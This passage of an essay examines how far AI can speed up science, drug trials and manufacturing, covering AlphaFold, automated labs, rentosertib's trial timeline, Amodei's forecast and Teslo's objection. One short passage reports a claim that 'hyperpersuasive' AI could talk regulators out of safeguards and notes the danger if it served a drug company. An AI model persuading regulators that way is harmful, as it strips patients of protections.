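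The agents may not have been the first to make the finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen scientist said it matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. This affects how much credit the agents deserve, but biologists still have to do the same experiments.

CRISPR itself shows how long those later steps can take. Japanese researchers reported its odd repeats in 1987, biologists turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and British regulators approved the first medicine based on it in 2023. Few people were studying the repeats until 2005, when researchers noticed that the sequences between them matched viral DNA. Claude agents can now make that sort of comparison in minutes, so AI could have shortened this part of the work. The experiments that proved what CRISPR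 does, and the work of turning it into a medicine, would have been much harder to speed up.

### After AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Within about a year, its public database held over 200 million predicted structures, compared with the roughly 200,000 that experimenters had measured in the previous half-century. The number of available structures had risen a thousandfold, but the number of new medicines did not rise on a similar scale.

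A chemist can use a protein's structure to see where a drug might attach, but not whether blocking the protein helps a patient, whether the drug reaches the right tissue, or whether it damages the liver. Finding the structure was a bottleneck for some projects, but for many others it was one of dozens of tasks, and the rest still had to be done.

AlphaFold doesn't seem to have reduced the demand for experiments either. A 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more newly measured structures. One likely reason is that a predicted shape makes it easier to interpret X-ray data from the real protein. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold 2, and patents were also more likely to cite it. But citations are at best an early sign of practical use, and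 laboratories that adopted AlphaFold quickly may have been more productive anyway.

### Predicted crystals

GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, predicts which crystals are stable, much as AlphaFold predicts protein structures. A neural network estimates the energy of candidate crystals, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checks the promising ones, and the results train the network for the next round. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing compounds with the same ingredients has lower energy. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million new structures and identified about 380,000 of them as the most stable.

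Other laboratories had already made 736 of the stable structures independently, which is good evidence that the method finds real crystals. The share already made isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. Chemists also can't work out how to make a crystal from its low energy alone. The ingredients may react to form something else first, or stay unmixed at any temperature a furnace can reach.

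It also doesn't show that a crystal would be useful. In their 2024 paper *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Some of the listed crystals contained radioactive elements too scarce for any manufacturer to use. A battery maker would have to search the list for crystals with the right properties, find a way to make them, and then start the cycling tests.

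### What automated laboratories can do

If experiments are the bottleneck, robots could do them. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions with Claude, includes a model of what would happen if physical work were not automated. According to Radar Digital (2026), in *Anthropic estimates AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16 times*, fully automating all non-physical work would raise output from the same research budget 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing. The gain would be three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work. By Amdahl's law, a single project in those fields could go at most 2.5 times faster. The model doesn't fully count the cost of equipment and materials, so the figure for laboratory sciences may be too high.

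Robots already run some experiments at a rate no human team could match. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's automated laboratory, had tested over 36,000 reaction mixtures for making protein outside living cells and had cut the cost of the protein by 40 percent. But it tested them in six rounds of about 6,000 each, so it could learn from the results only six times.

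At A-Lab, part of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, the weakness was instead unreliable automated analysis. Its robots mix powders, heat them and X-ray the product, and software then works out what they have made. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms are arranged less regularly than in the predicted crystal. Better AI could fix this, since the robots worked quickly and the problem was in interpreting the X-ray patterns.

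Other limits are physical. Cells take time to grow and reactions take time to finish, even when robots run the experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that the experiments robots can do are still "mostly some chemistry experiments", and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Google DeepMind, which is investing in them, says that they suit only some fields and are still early in development. It wants governments to build shared facilities, and notes that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network.

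But much of the waiting in laboratories comes from how people schedule and process the work, not from how long experiments take. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a routine check of a compound's identity and purity. The instruments need only minutes, and the contract laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on processing for one of the two measurements. Yet its report arrived four days after the first measurement, partly because its chemists analyse molecules one at a time and other work comes up in between. Claude processed the raw files and wrote a report within 25 minutes, and its purity figure of 96.4 percent was close to the laboratory's 96.33. Delays of this kind could shrink quickly even if experiments ran no faster.

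### How far simulation can replace experiments

A reliable simulation would make the experiment unnecessary. Materials scientists come closest to this, because they know the equations that govern electrons and can solve them approximately. This let researchers identify which of two million crystals were probably stable without making them. But the approximations omit some things, including much of the disorder that caused trouble at A-Lab.

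Biologists have no comparable equations for a living cell, so their models have to learn from experiments. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes "virtual cell" models as a new frontier. These models aim to predict, without laboratory work, how cells will respond to drugs and genetic changes. In an early test, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared several deep-learning models with very simple statistical ones on predicting the effects of switching a gene on or off, and none of the deep-learning models did better. Newer models may do better.

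AlphaFold is the best reason to expect that AI models will replace laboratory experiments. It replaced measurement of protein structures for many purposes because experimenters had spent fifty years collecting those structures in one public archive, in one format, and because the sequences of related proteins contained further evolutionary clues. Few other parts of biology have a comparable archive. Models of more complex experiments also need more data, which is hard to get. Laboratories may therefore have to run many more experiments to collect that data before models can reduce the number needed. A much more intelligent AI might learn more from the same data, but it would still need some way to find out when its predictions were wrong.

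### Choosing better experiments

AI can also reduce the number of experiments by picking the ones most likely to work. In the protein half of the same study, Anthropic had Claude design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs against 15 targets. Of these designs, 354 attached, and at least one worked for 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was between 22 and 35 percent depending on the set-up, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent.

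At the typical rate, the two companies would have had to test between 2,400 and 3,500 designs to find as many, so Claude cut the laboratory work by roughly half. This comparison is loose, since the typical rate comes from other targets and most of Claude's targets were well-studied benchmarks. Claude finished its designs in 24 to 48 hours, but laboratory tests of such designs take weeks. A higher success rate saves laboratory capacity, but even a perfect one would not have made the tests faster. Against one target, a large and flexible bacterial protein, none of Claude's 90 designs was a confirmed success.

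Where each test depends on the last, better choices save calendar time as well. Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, looked for the least damaging of 224 ways to charge a battery quickly. Their software predicted each cell's lifetime from its early cycles and used the predictions to decide what to test next. It found good charging methods in 16 days, while running every candidate to the end would have taken over 500. The prediction model was trained on cells of the same type, so the method would save less time on batteries with an unfamiliar cathode.

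Choosing well among open-ended ideas is harder. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) asked scientists to judge ideas that AI had generated from their own papers, and 6,749 replied. AI systems that rated the same ideas agreed only weakly with the scientists. A model trained on the scientists' ratings did much better and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

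But ideas that experts agree with can still be wrong, and the scientists tended to favour ideas that resembled their own. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a kind of scarring. He chose two from his own reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his worked, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring, though they may still fail in patients. Five drugs are far too few to show that AI chooses better than experts, but the results do show why a laboratory that can run only a few experiments might want a second opinion, even one its experts disagree with.

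## Clinical trials and the approval of medicines

Two of the drugs that Co-Scientist chose blocked scarring in human liver cells. Before a company could sell either one as a treatment for liver fibrosis, it would have to convince a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, that the drug works in people without doing them too much harm. For medicines, testing and approval are usually the longest part of the path from discovery to everyday use.

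### The three phases

Developers test a new drug on people in three rounds, each larger than the last, so that a dangerous or useless drug reaches as few people as possible. The FDA's patient guide *Step 3* gives typical figures.

| Phase | Main purpose | People | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a safe dose and the immediate side effects | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
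| 2 | Look for signs of benefit and more side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Show a benefit and catch rarer side effects | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

Before phase 1, the developer sends the FDA its animal results and trial plans, and the agency has 30 days to review them. After phase 3, the developer applies for approval, normally with data from two large controlled trials. In these trials, some patients get the drug and others get a placebo or an existing treatment.

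Of 1,000 drugs that enter phase 1, about 700 go on to phase 2 and 231 to phase 3, and between 58 and 69, or about 6 percent, pass all three. The FDA's phase 3 success rate of 25 to 30 percent is lower than some other estimates. An older count in CenterWatch, a trade publication on clinical trials, found that 62 percent of phase 3 trials succeeded, which would raise the overall success rate to 14 percent. Part of the gap may arise because CenterWatch counted trials rather than drugs, and a drug usually has to succeed in two phase 3 trials.

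If AI chose drugs well enough that two-thirds of them passed phase 2 instead of one-third, the same 1,000 candidates would yield 116 to 139 medicines, twice as many as before. Each medicine would still spend as long in trials as it does now.

Better odds of success can still shorten the wait for people whose disease has no treatment. If companies try one drug at a time, and each attempt takes three years to reach the end of phase 2, a one-in-three chance of success means nine years of trying on average, while a two-in-three chance means four and a half. The wait shortens less where several companies already test rival drugs side by side.

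David Shaywitz describes a similar calculation in the Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). He and his co-authors on a 2026 review of AI in drug development modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates across the whole process, and found that raising clinical success rates, especially around phase 2, had the greatest effect. Much AI work instead goes into finding molecules that attach to a target, because researchers have plenty of data for it.

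### Where the years go

Most drugs spend five to seven years in trials, Ken Getz of the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development told CenterWatch. Patients take the drug for only part of that time. Before a trial can start, the developer has to write the plan, make the drug to a medical standard, get an ethics committee's approval and agree on a contract with each hospital. Most of this work is writing documents and waiting for replies. AI can write the documents in minutes, but the hospitals and committees would also have to work faster.

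Recruitment often takes longer than treatment. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise an antibody for severe asthma and is testing it in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic*, the first patient received the antibody in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolling patients in the first half of 2028. The main results should follow within about a year. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), the investor Bijan Salehizadeh says he fears AI companies will concentrate on easier work, such as statistics and regulatory writing, rather than on opening sites and enrolling patients around the world.

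Follow-up is the part of a trial whose length biology determines. Doctors can judge a psoriasis drug by looking at a patient's skin after 16 weeks, but a drug against ageing might need decades of follow-up unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts its effect. As with the battery cells, adding patients doesn't make the disease progress faster in any of them.

Safety testing also requires a minimum number of patients, however well the drug is designed. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people on the drug to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Regulators can accept a smaller trial and watch for rare harms after approval, but then the public bears more of the risk.

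The last part is the regulator's review. The FDA takes two months to accept an application, then normally aims to decide within ten months, or six if it gives the drug priority. Staff numbers, law and caution determine how long this takes, so AI could shorten it considerably if the agency wanted it to.

### Rentosertib, from target to phase 3

Rentosertib is the best example of how these delays add up for a drug discovered by AI. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, is developing it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. The two main drugs for the disease slow the damage but don't reverse it. Insilico's software compared data from diseased tissue with the scientific literature and ranked an enzyme called TNIK as the most promising target. A second program then designed molecules to block it.

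Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that going from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. Insilico says early discovery usually takes the industry two and a half to four years, so AI may have saved one to two and a half years. The dates of the later steps come mostly from Insilico's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* and *AI Meets IPF*.

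| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Software identifies TNIK as a target |
| February 2021 | Insilico chooses rentosertib as its candidate |
| 2021 | Tests in people begin with a tiny dose, followed by phase 1 trials |
| June 2023 | First patient joins phase 2a in China |
| August 2024 | Last patient completes phase 2a |
| June 2025 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the results |
| July 2026 | Insilico announces phase 3 |
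| September 2026 | First patient receives the drug in phase 3 |
| October 2029 | Expected date of the main phase 3 results |

The main phase 1 trial tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people. Phase 2a, a small, early form of phase 2, enrolled 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals. Researchers assigned 17 of them to a placebo and 18 to each of three dosing schedules, and neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient received. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a deep breath had risen by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo.

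The result is encouraging, but the groups were small. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, ran from a gain of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres on the highest dose, and from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6 millilitres on the placebo. The difference between the two groups, calculated roughly from those ranges, is 119 millilitres, plus or minus about 125, so chance could still explain it. The trial met its main aim, which was to test safety, although some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. AJMC, a journal on managed care, reports that the quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive".

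A standard formula gives the number of patients needed to confirm such a difference:

patients per group ≈ 16 × (spread between patients / difference between groups)²

This calculation assumes a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Judging by the confidence intervals, the spread in patients' results in phase 2a was about 180 millilitres. If rentosertib's true advantage is 119 millilitres, about 37 patients per group would be enough. If it is half as large, the trial needs about 147 per group, four times as many. A trial of a very effective drug therefore needs far fewer patients, but each must still take it for just as long.

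Phase 3 will treat about 320 patients for 52 weeks at 47 centres. If each centre recruits as fast as those in phase 2a did, filling the trial will take about 19 months. At the incidence Ren and colleagues cite, 6.8 cases per 100,000 people a year, about 320 Americans develop the disease every five days, so its rarity explains little of this wait. A system that offered every new patient a place could fill a trial of this size very quickly.

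If the results arrive in October 2029, the path from target to phase 3 result will have taken about ten years. Even if AI had found both the target and the molecule in a day, it would still have taken more than eight and a half years. The two treatment periods take up less than 15 of the 76 months between the first patient in phase 2a and the expected phase 3 result.

The longest gap so far was the 25 months between the last phase 2a patient finishing, in August 2024, and the first phase 3 patient starting. During that time Insilico analysed and published its results, planned a larger trial and prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong. The gap was this long even though, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*, the company skipped phase 2b, the larger second half of phase 2.

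### Zasocitinib and the record so far

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is the drug closest to becoming the first approved medicine labeled an AI drug. Two phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 participants, compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill (Chovatiya, 2026, *Q&A*). After 16 weeks, 69 to 71 percent of those on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13 percent on the placebo. In a further trial against deucravacitinib, an older pill that blocks the same protein, 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib (Campbell, 2026, *EADV 2026*). Pharmaphorum expects the FDA's decision in mid-March 2027 (*FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

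People disagree about how much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Dermatology Times calls the design "AI-assisted", which seems fair. But scientists already knew the target, and Peter Tummino, head of research at Nimbus, has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". AI deserves much more credit for rentosertib, because software proposed both its target and its molecule. Whatever AI's contribution, zasocitinib will have taken about seven years to go from a promising compound in 2020 to an FDA decision, even though it works well and its effects are visible on the skin within months.

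Other AI candidates have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, that Verge Genomics identified with AI. It never got beyond an early trial. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment proved safe in phase 2a in 2023 but did no better than a placebo against itching and inflammation. Recursion, another AI drug company, tested a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain and saw hopeful signs on brain scans after a year. Longer follow-up didn't confirm them, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025. A shorter trial would have given misleading results.

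In the best-known count, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1 succeeded, a rate well above the historical average. In phase 2 only four of ten succeeded, which is close to the usual rate, though with so few drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The pattern still makes sense, because software can learn from existing data which molecules are likely to be toxic or to break down too soon, and this helps mainly in phase 1. It is harder to predict whether blocking a particular protein will relieve a disease, and developers mostly find that out in phase 2.

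In their review, Shaywitz and colleagues call AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". The drugs in these counts come from older AI systems, because a drug that finishes phase 2 today usually entered development years ago. Today's models may choose better drugs, but because of the same delay, nobody will know for some years.

### How COVID-19 vaccines went faster

The American company Moderna settled the design of its coronavirus vaccine on January 13, 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, though the design drew on years of earlier research. The first volunteer received the vaccine on March 16. The FDA authorised it for emergency use on December 18, eleven months after Moderna settled the design and a week after authorising a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech.

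The companies saved time by running steps in parallel. Moderna began phase 2 while phase 1 was still running, and started phase 3 in July before phase 2 had finished. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the phases in one continuous trial. Both teams sent data to the FDA as it came in, and began making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

This was expensive, so somebody had to bear the risk of failure. The US government committed up to $955 million to Moderna's development work and about $1.5 billion to buy 100 million doses. Pfizer paid for its own trials and factories, but it had a $1.95 billion government order, payable if the FDA authorised the vaccine.

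Few drugs justify that kind of spending. If a company builds a $100 million factory before phase 3 for a drug with a 30 percent chance of passing, it wastes $70 million on average. At a 90 percent chance, it wastes $10 million on average. Better predictions from AI could therefore shorten development by making it worthwhile to overlap steps that companies now take one after another.

The vaccine trials also finished quickly because infections were common. Pfizer's plan called for a final analysis after 164 people had fallen ill. With over 43,000 volunteers and a wave of infections that autumn, the trial reached 170 cases in under four months. If the disease had been ten times rarer, the trial would have needed several years or ten times as many people.

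The vaccine's large effect also shortened the trial. Of the 170 people who fell ill, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine. With a vaccine that effective, even the first 30 cases would split about 29 to 1, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. A vaccine that prevented only 30 percent of cases would split them about 18 to 12, and researchers would have to wait for many more cases to tell whether it worked.

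Amodei argues that even nine months was too slow and that the vaccines should perhaps have been approved in about two. But Pfizer gave its two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second, which adds up to nearly three months. To meet Amodei's figure, the FDA would have had to authorise the vaccine with less safety data and probably before it knew how well the vaccine worked. That might have been the right choice in a pandemic, but it would have been riskier, and greater intelligence would not have removed the need to choose between speed and evidence.

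### Current ways to go faster

The FDA can speed up its own review. Since 2007 it has rewarded companies that develop drugs for certain neglected diseases with a voucher for a faster review of another drug. The voucher saves about four months, and companies have often paid around $100 million or more for one. In June 2025 the agency announced the national priority voucher, which is meant to cut review from ten to twelve months to one or two. For a drug like rentosertib, that would save less than a year out of more than ten. Hurried reviewers may also miss a problem, and the broad criteria for awarding these vouchers could allow favouritism.

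A surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, saves time in the trial itself. For example, a cancer trial can measure the size of a tumour instead of how long people live. Chen and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points Rather Than Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* that measuring how long a cancer stays under control, instead of survival, shortens a trial by about 11 months. Rentosertib's trials already use a surrogate, because they measure patients' breathing instead of their survival.

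The danger of relying on a surrogate is that a drug can improve it without helping the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a trial found that patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) looked at 46 cancer approvals based on this kind of early evidence. More than five years later, follow-up trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 20 of them.

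AI may well find better surrogates. In rentosertib's phase 2a trial, for example, levels of a protein linked to scarring fell most in the patients whose breathing improved most. But researchers can trust a new surrogate only after comparing it with what eventually happens to patients, so the first trials to use it have to be long. The Institute for Progress, a think-tank in Washington, says validating one endpoint took 12 years, and blames fragmented data and misaligned incentives. AI could do the analysis quickly if companies agreed to pool their results.

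For some infections, researchers can infect volunteers on purpose instead of waiting for them to fall ill. In 2016 the FDA approved a cholera vaccine based largely on one of these human challenge trials, which enrolled 197 people. The vaccine was 90 percent effective when volunteers drank cholera bacteria ten days after vaccination, and 80 percent effective after three months. An ordinary trial might have needed thousands of people in a place with an outbreak. Challenge trials are ethical only if doctors can reliably treat the infection or if it is very unlikely to do lasting harm. The volunteers are usually young and healthy, so the results may not hold for older people, and a small trial can't detect rare side effects.

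Companies can also run trials where recruitment is faster. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that the company chose China for phase 2a because the country has many patients and enrols them very efficiently. The Chinese trial filled its 71 places in nine months. A similar American trial, which planned to enrol 60 people and got the FDA's permission at around the same time, was still recruiting two years later.

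Companies may lose some of that time when they seek approval elsewhere. In 2022 the FDA turned down a lung cancer drug that its developers had tested only in China, and asked for a trial that better represented American patients. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial is also entirely in China, so American patients may have to wait for another trial.

### Amodei's forecast and Teslo's objection

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. Likely results include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases and eliminating most cancers. He reasons that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology, with gene editing and better microscopes as examples. The same few people often make these discoveries, and many could have come years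 earlier, which suggests that a shortage of talent limits them. He thinks AI could make them at ten times the present rate or more, but he doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

Amodei expects clinical trials to delay new medicines much less than they do now. He acknowledges the bureaucracy but argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so only a huge study can show whether it is worth taking. Better drugs would need smaller trials, and he assumes a drug could go from start to finish in about a year.

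The forecast depends heavily on that one-year figure. If trials continue to take seven years, only medicines discovered in the first three years of a ten-year period will reach patients before it ends, and none will in a five-year period. The number of drugs is less of an obstacle. The present trial system could deliver ten times as many medicines if the share of candidates that pass all three phases rose from 6 to 60 percent, which would require a success rate of about 84 percent in each phase. That would be a large improvement, but greater intelligence might achieve it.

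Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who works on trial reform at the Institute for Progress, thinks Amodei is wrong about the main obstacle. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei repeated his guess that trials would come to take about a year as AI designed better drugs. Teslo calls this common view flawed in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She made the broader case in July 2026 in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026). She estimates that trials take about seven years and cost over a billion dollars per drug, and expects regulation and trials to hold medicine back more than ever as AI speeds up the earlier stages.

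Teslo also points out that the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research has fallen for decades, even though scientists' tools have improved enormously. This trend is called Eroom's law, after Moore's law spelled backwards, because Moore's law says that computer chips keep getting better. It is a good reason to doubt that better science automatically leads to more medicines. But Teslo notes that the decline has eased in the past decade, and the reasons partly support both sides. Genetics has helped companies pick better targets, as Amodei would expect. Companies have also moved towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often ask for less evidence.

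She also cites "baby KJ", an infant whom doctors saved with a gene-editing treatment made for him alone. The scientists know how to do the same for other children, but can't do it easily because manufacturing costs too much, partly because of regulatory requirements. More intelligence might reduce those costs, but regulators could reduce them sooner by changing the requirements.

Teslo describes a reply to her argument that she heard at dinner from someone who works at an AI company. He said that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and already beats professional debaters on some tests. If so, it could presumably talk regulators and politicians into removing the obstacles. Amodei suggests more modestly that AI could help improve the trial system or set up new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy.

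Reform is possible. AIDS activists protested outside the FDA in 1988, and by 1992 the agency had formal rules for approving drugs on early evidence. That year Congress also let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and over the next decade typical review times fell from more than two years to just over one. But the activists could point to a deadly epidemic, and the companies could offer money. Winning a debate creates much less pressure for reform. As Teslo points out, the technology to build better housing has existed for decades, yet housing costs more than ever because the obstacle is political. People who benefit from a rule can also use AI to defend it.

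Even if an AI persuaded a regulator to approve a drug after 12 weeks of testing, the approval wouldn't show what the drug does to patients after a year. Patients would lose a safeguard, which would be especially worrying if the AI worked for the company selling the drug. Persuasion is much more useful against delays that produce no knowledge, such as slow contracts, repeated ethics reviews and trials with too few participants.

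Those delays are long enough for reform to make a large difference. A drug like rentosertib needs about a week of doses in healthy people, then 12 weeks and finally 52 weeks in patients, or 15 months in total. If each of the two patient trials took three months to enrol and the review took another three, with no gaps in between, the drug could go from its first human dose to approval in two years. Rentosertib itself will probably take eight or nine years, if it succeeds at all. Two years is still twice what Amodei assumes, but it would let medicines discovered in the first eight years of his ten-year period reach patients before the period ends. His forecast therefore depends on the reforms that Teslo wants as well as on better drugs.

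## Factories, power supply and construction

After a regulator approves a product, someone still has to make it. In 2020 the vaccine makers saved months by producing doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The maker of a new battery, robot or chip usually needs a new production line first, and often a new building and a bigger power supply.

### What retooling involves

Retooling means changing a factory over to a new product. The first step is to get the machines, and while standard machinery arrives within weeks, specialised equipment can take over a year. A press can stamp thousands of different parts, but each part needs its own dies, the hard blocks that shape the metal. A carmaker also buys many of its parts from suppliers, which have to retool as well.

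Engineers then qualify the process, which means running trial batches on the real line and adjusting it until every batch comes out the same. Workers learn their new jobs on those batches. Even then output climbs slowly, because many of the first products are faulty. Manufacturers call the share of good ones the yield. If a product goes through *n* steps and each step succeeds with probability *q*, then

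yield = *q*^*n*

Making a modern memory chip takes about a thousand steps. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, only 37 percent of the chips work, but at 99.99 percent, 90 percent of them do. AI could help a lot with raising the success rate, since tracing a fault to one step in a thousand is largely a search through sensor records. But a silicon wafer spends around three months in the factory, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait most of that time to find out whether the change helped.

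### Bombers, electric cars and memory chips

The most famous case of a car company switching to a different product is Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan. The US government asked Ford to build 1,200 B-24 bombers in December 1940, and construction of the plant began the following April, according to Weber (2001), in *A Historical Perspective*. Ford built a new factory instead of converting an old one. The plane was also far more complicated than what Ford was used to building. A car of the time had about 15,000 parts, while a B-24 had 450,000 by Assembly Magazine's count.

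Ford needed about a year to build its Willow Run bomber plant and two more to reach the promised rate of about one plane an hour. The first bomber left the line within 14 months of groundbreaking, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame*. But SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* gives a total of only 56 complete planes for 1942, and 37 for January 1943. The plant reached the promised rate in April 1944, when its workers finished 453 planes in 468 hours, according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

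Money and urgency helped Ford get the building, machines and workforce, but did much less to help with the learning that followed. In one way urgency made that learning harder, because the army kept improving the plane while Ford's methods depended on a fixed design. The army made eight sets of design changes before the end of 1941 alone, and each change required expensive updates to the line. An AI system could have redrawn the parts overnight, but toolmakers would still have had to cut new dies. Faster discoveries would make this problem worse, because a manufacturer that keeps getting better designs has to choose between sticking with an old one and never reaching full production speed.

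Converting a plant to make a similar product takes much less time than building a new one in most Western countries, which takes two years or more. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, gives eight to ten months for Ford's conversion of its Louisville factory from petrol to electric cars. It puts the usual time for building a new plant in China at 10 to 12 months, and the fastest at six to nine.

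Tesla's Shanghai factory is the standard example of how fast China can build. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and was making trial cars eight months later. Local officials sped up the permits, and crews worked around the clock. Unlike Ford at Willow Run, Tesla already had experience with the product, having spent a difficult couple of years learning to make the same car in California. Even so, the plant took until 2021 to deliver nearly half a million cars in a year.

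Chip factories take longer to build. Micron, one of three companies that make most of the world's memory chips, announced a huge plant in New York State in 2022. It poured the first concrete for the building on July 9, 2026, and expects the first chips in 2029 (박, 2026, *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산*, a Korean news report). On the same day, Micron raised its planned American investment to more than $250 billion. Chen (2026), in *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout*, describes the New York work as ahead of schedule, though Micron had originally hoped to start building in 2024.

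| Factory | Decision | Building starts | First product | High output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run | December 1940 | April 1941 | 1942 | April 1944 |
| Tesla Shanghai | July 2018 | January 2019 | Autumn 2019 | 2021 |
| Micron New York | October 2022 | 2026 | 2029 (expected) | After 2029 |

Wartime economies show how much output growth can speed up when cost hardly matters. Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth before and after several sudden jumps in demand. American fighter production went from multiplying by 1.25 each year to multiplying by 2.8, and tank production went from 2.57 to 4.47. Synthetic rubber production sped up the most, from no growth to a yearly multiple of 4.65, but the industry still took four years to build. American and European production of shells for Ukraine went from no growth to a yearly multiple of only 1.7. In the cases most like robots, the yearly multiple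 rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

Those wartime factories took steel, machine tools and workers from the rest of the economy. A government can redirect these resources to tanks by stopping car production, but it would be harder to do this for a hundred new products at once.

### The memory shortage of 2026

AI data centres' demand for memory is the best current example of demand exceeding what factories can produce. The companies building these centres need huge amounts of memory and will pay very high prices for it. According to the market researcher IDC, AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the world's available memory capacity. Phones and computers use much of the rest.

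*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises IDC's December 2026 forecasts, which show how this has affected other buyers.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.09 billion (down 14%) | 953 million (down 12.6%) |
| Average phone price | up 28.7% | up 16.5%, to $682 |
| PCs shipped | 255 million (down 13.9%) | 227 million (down 11.2%) |

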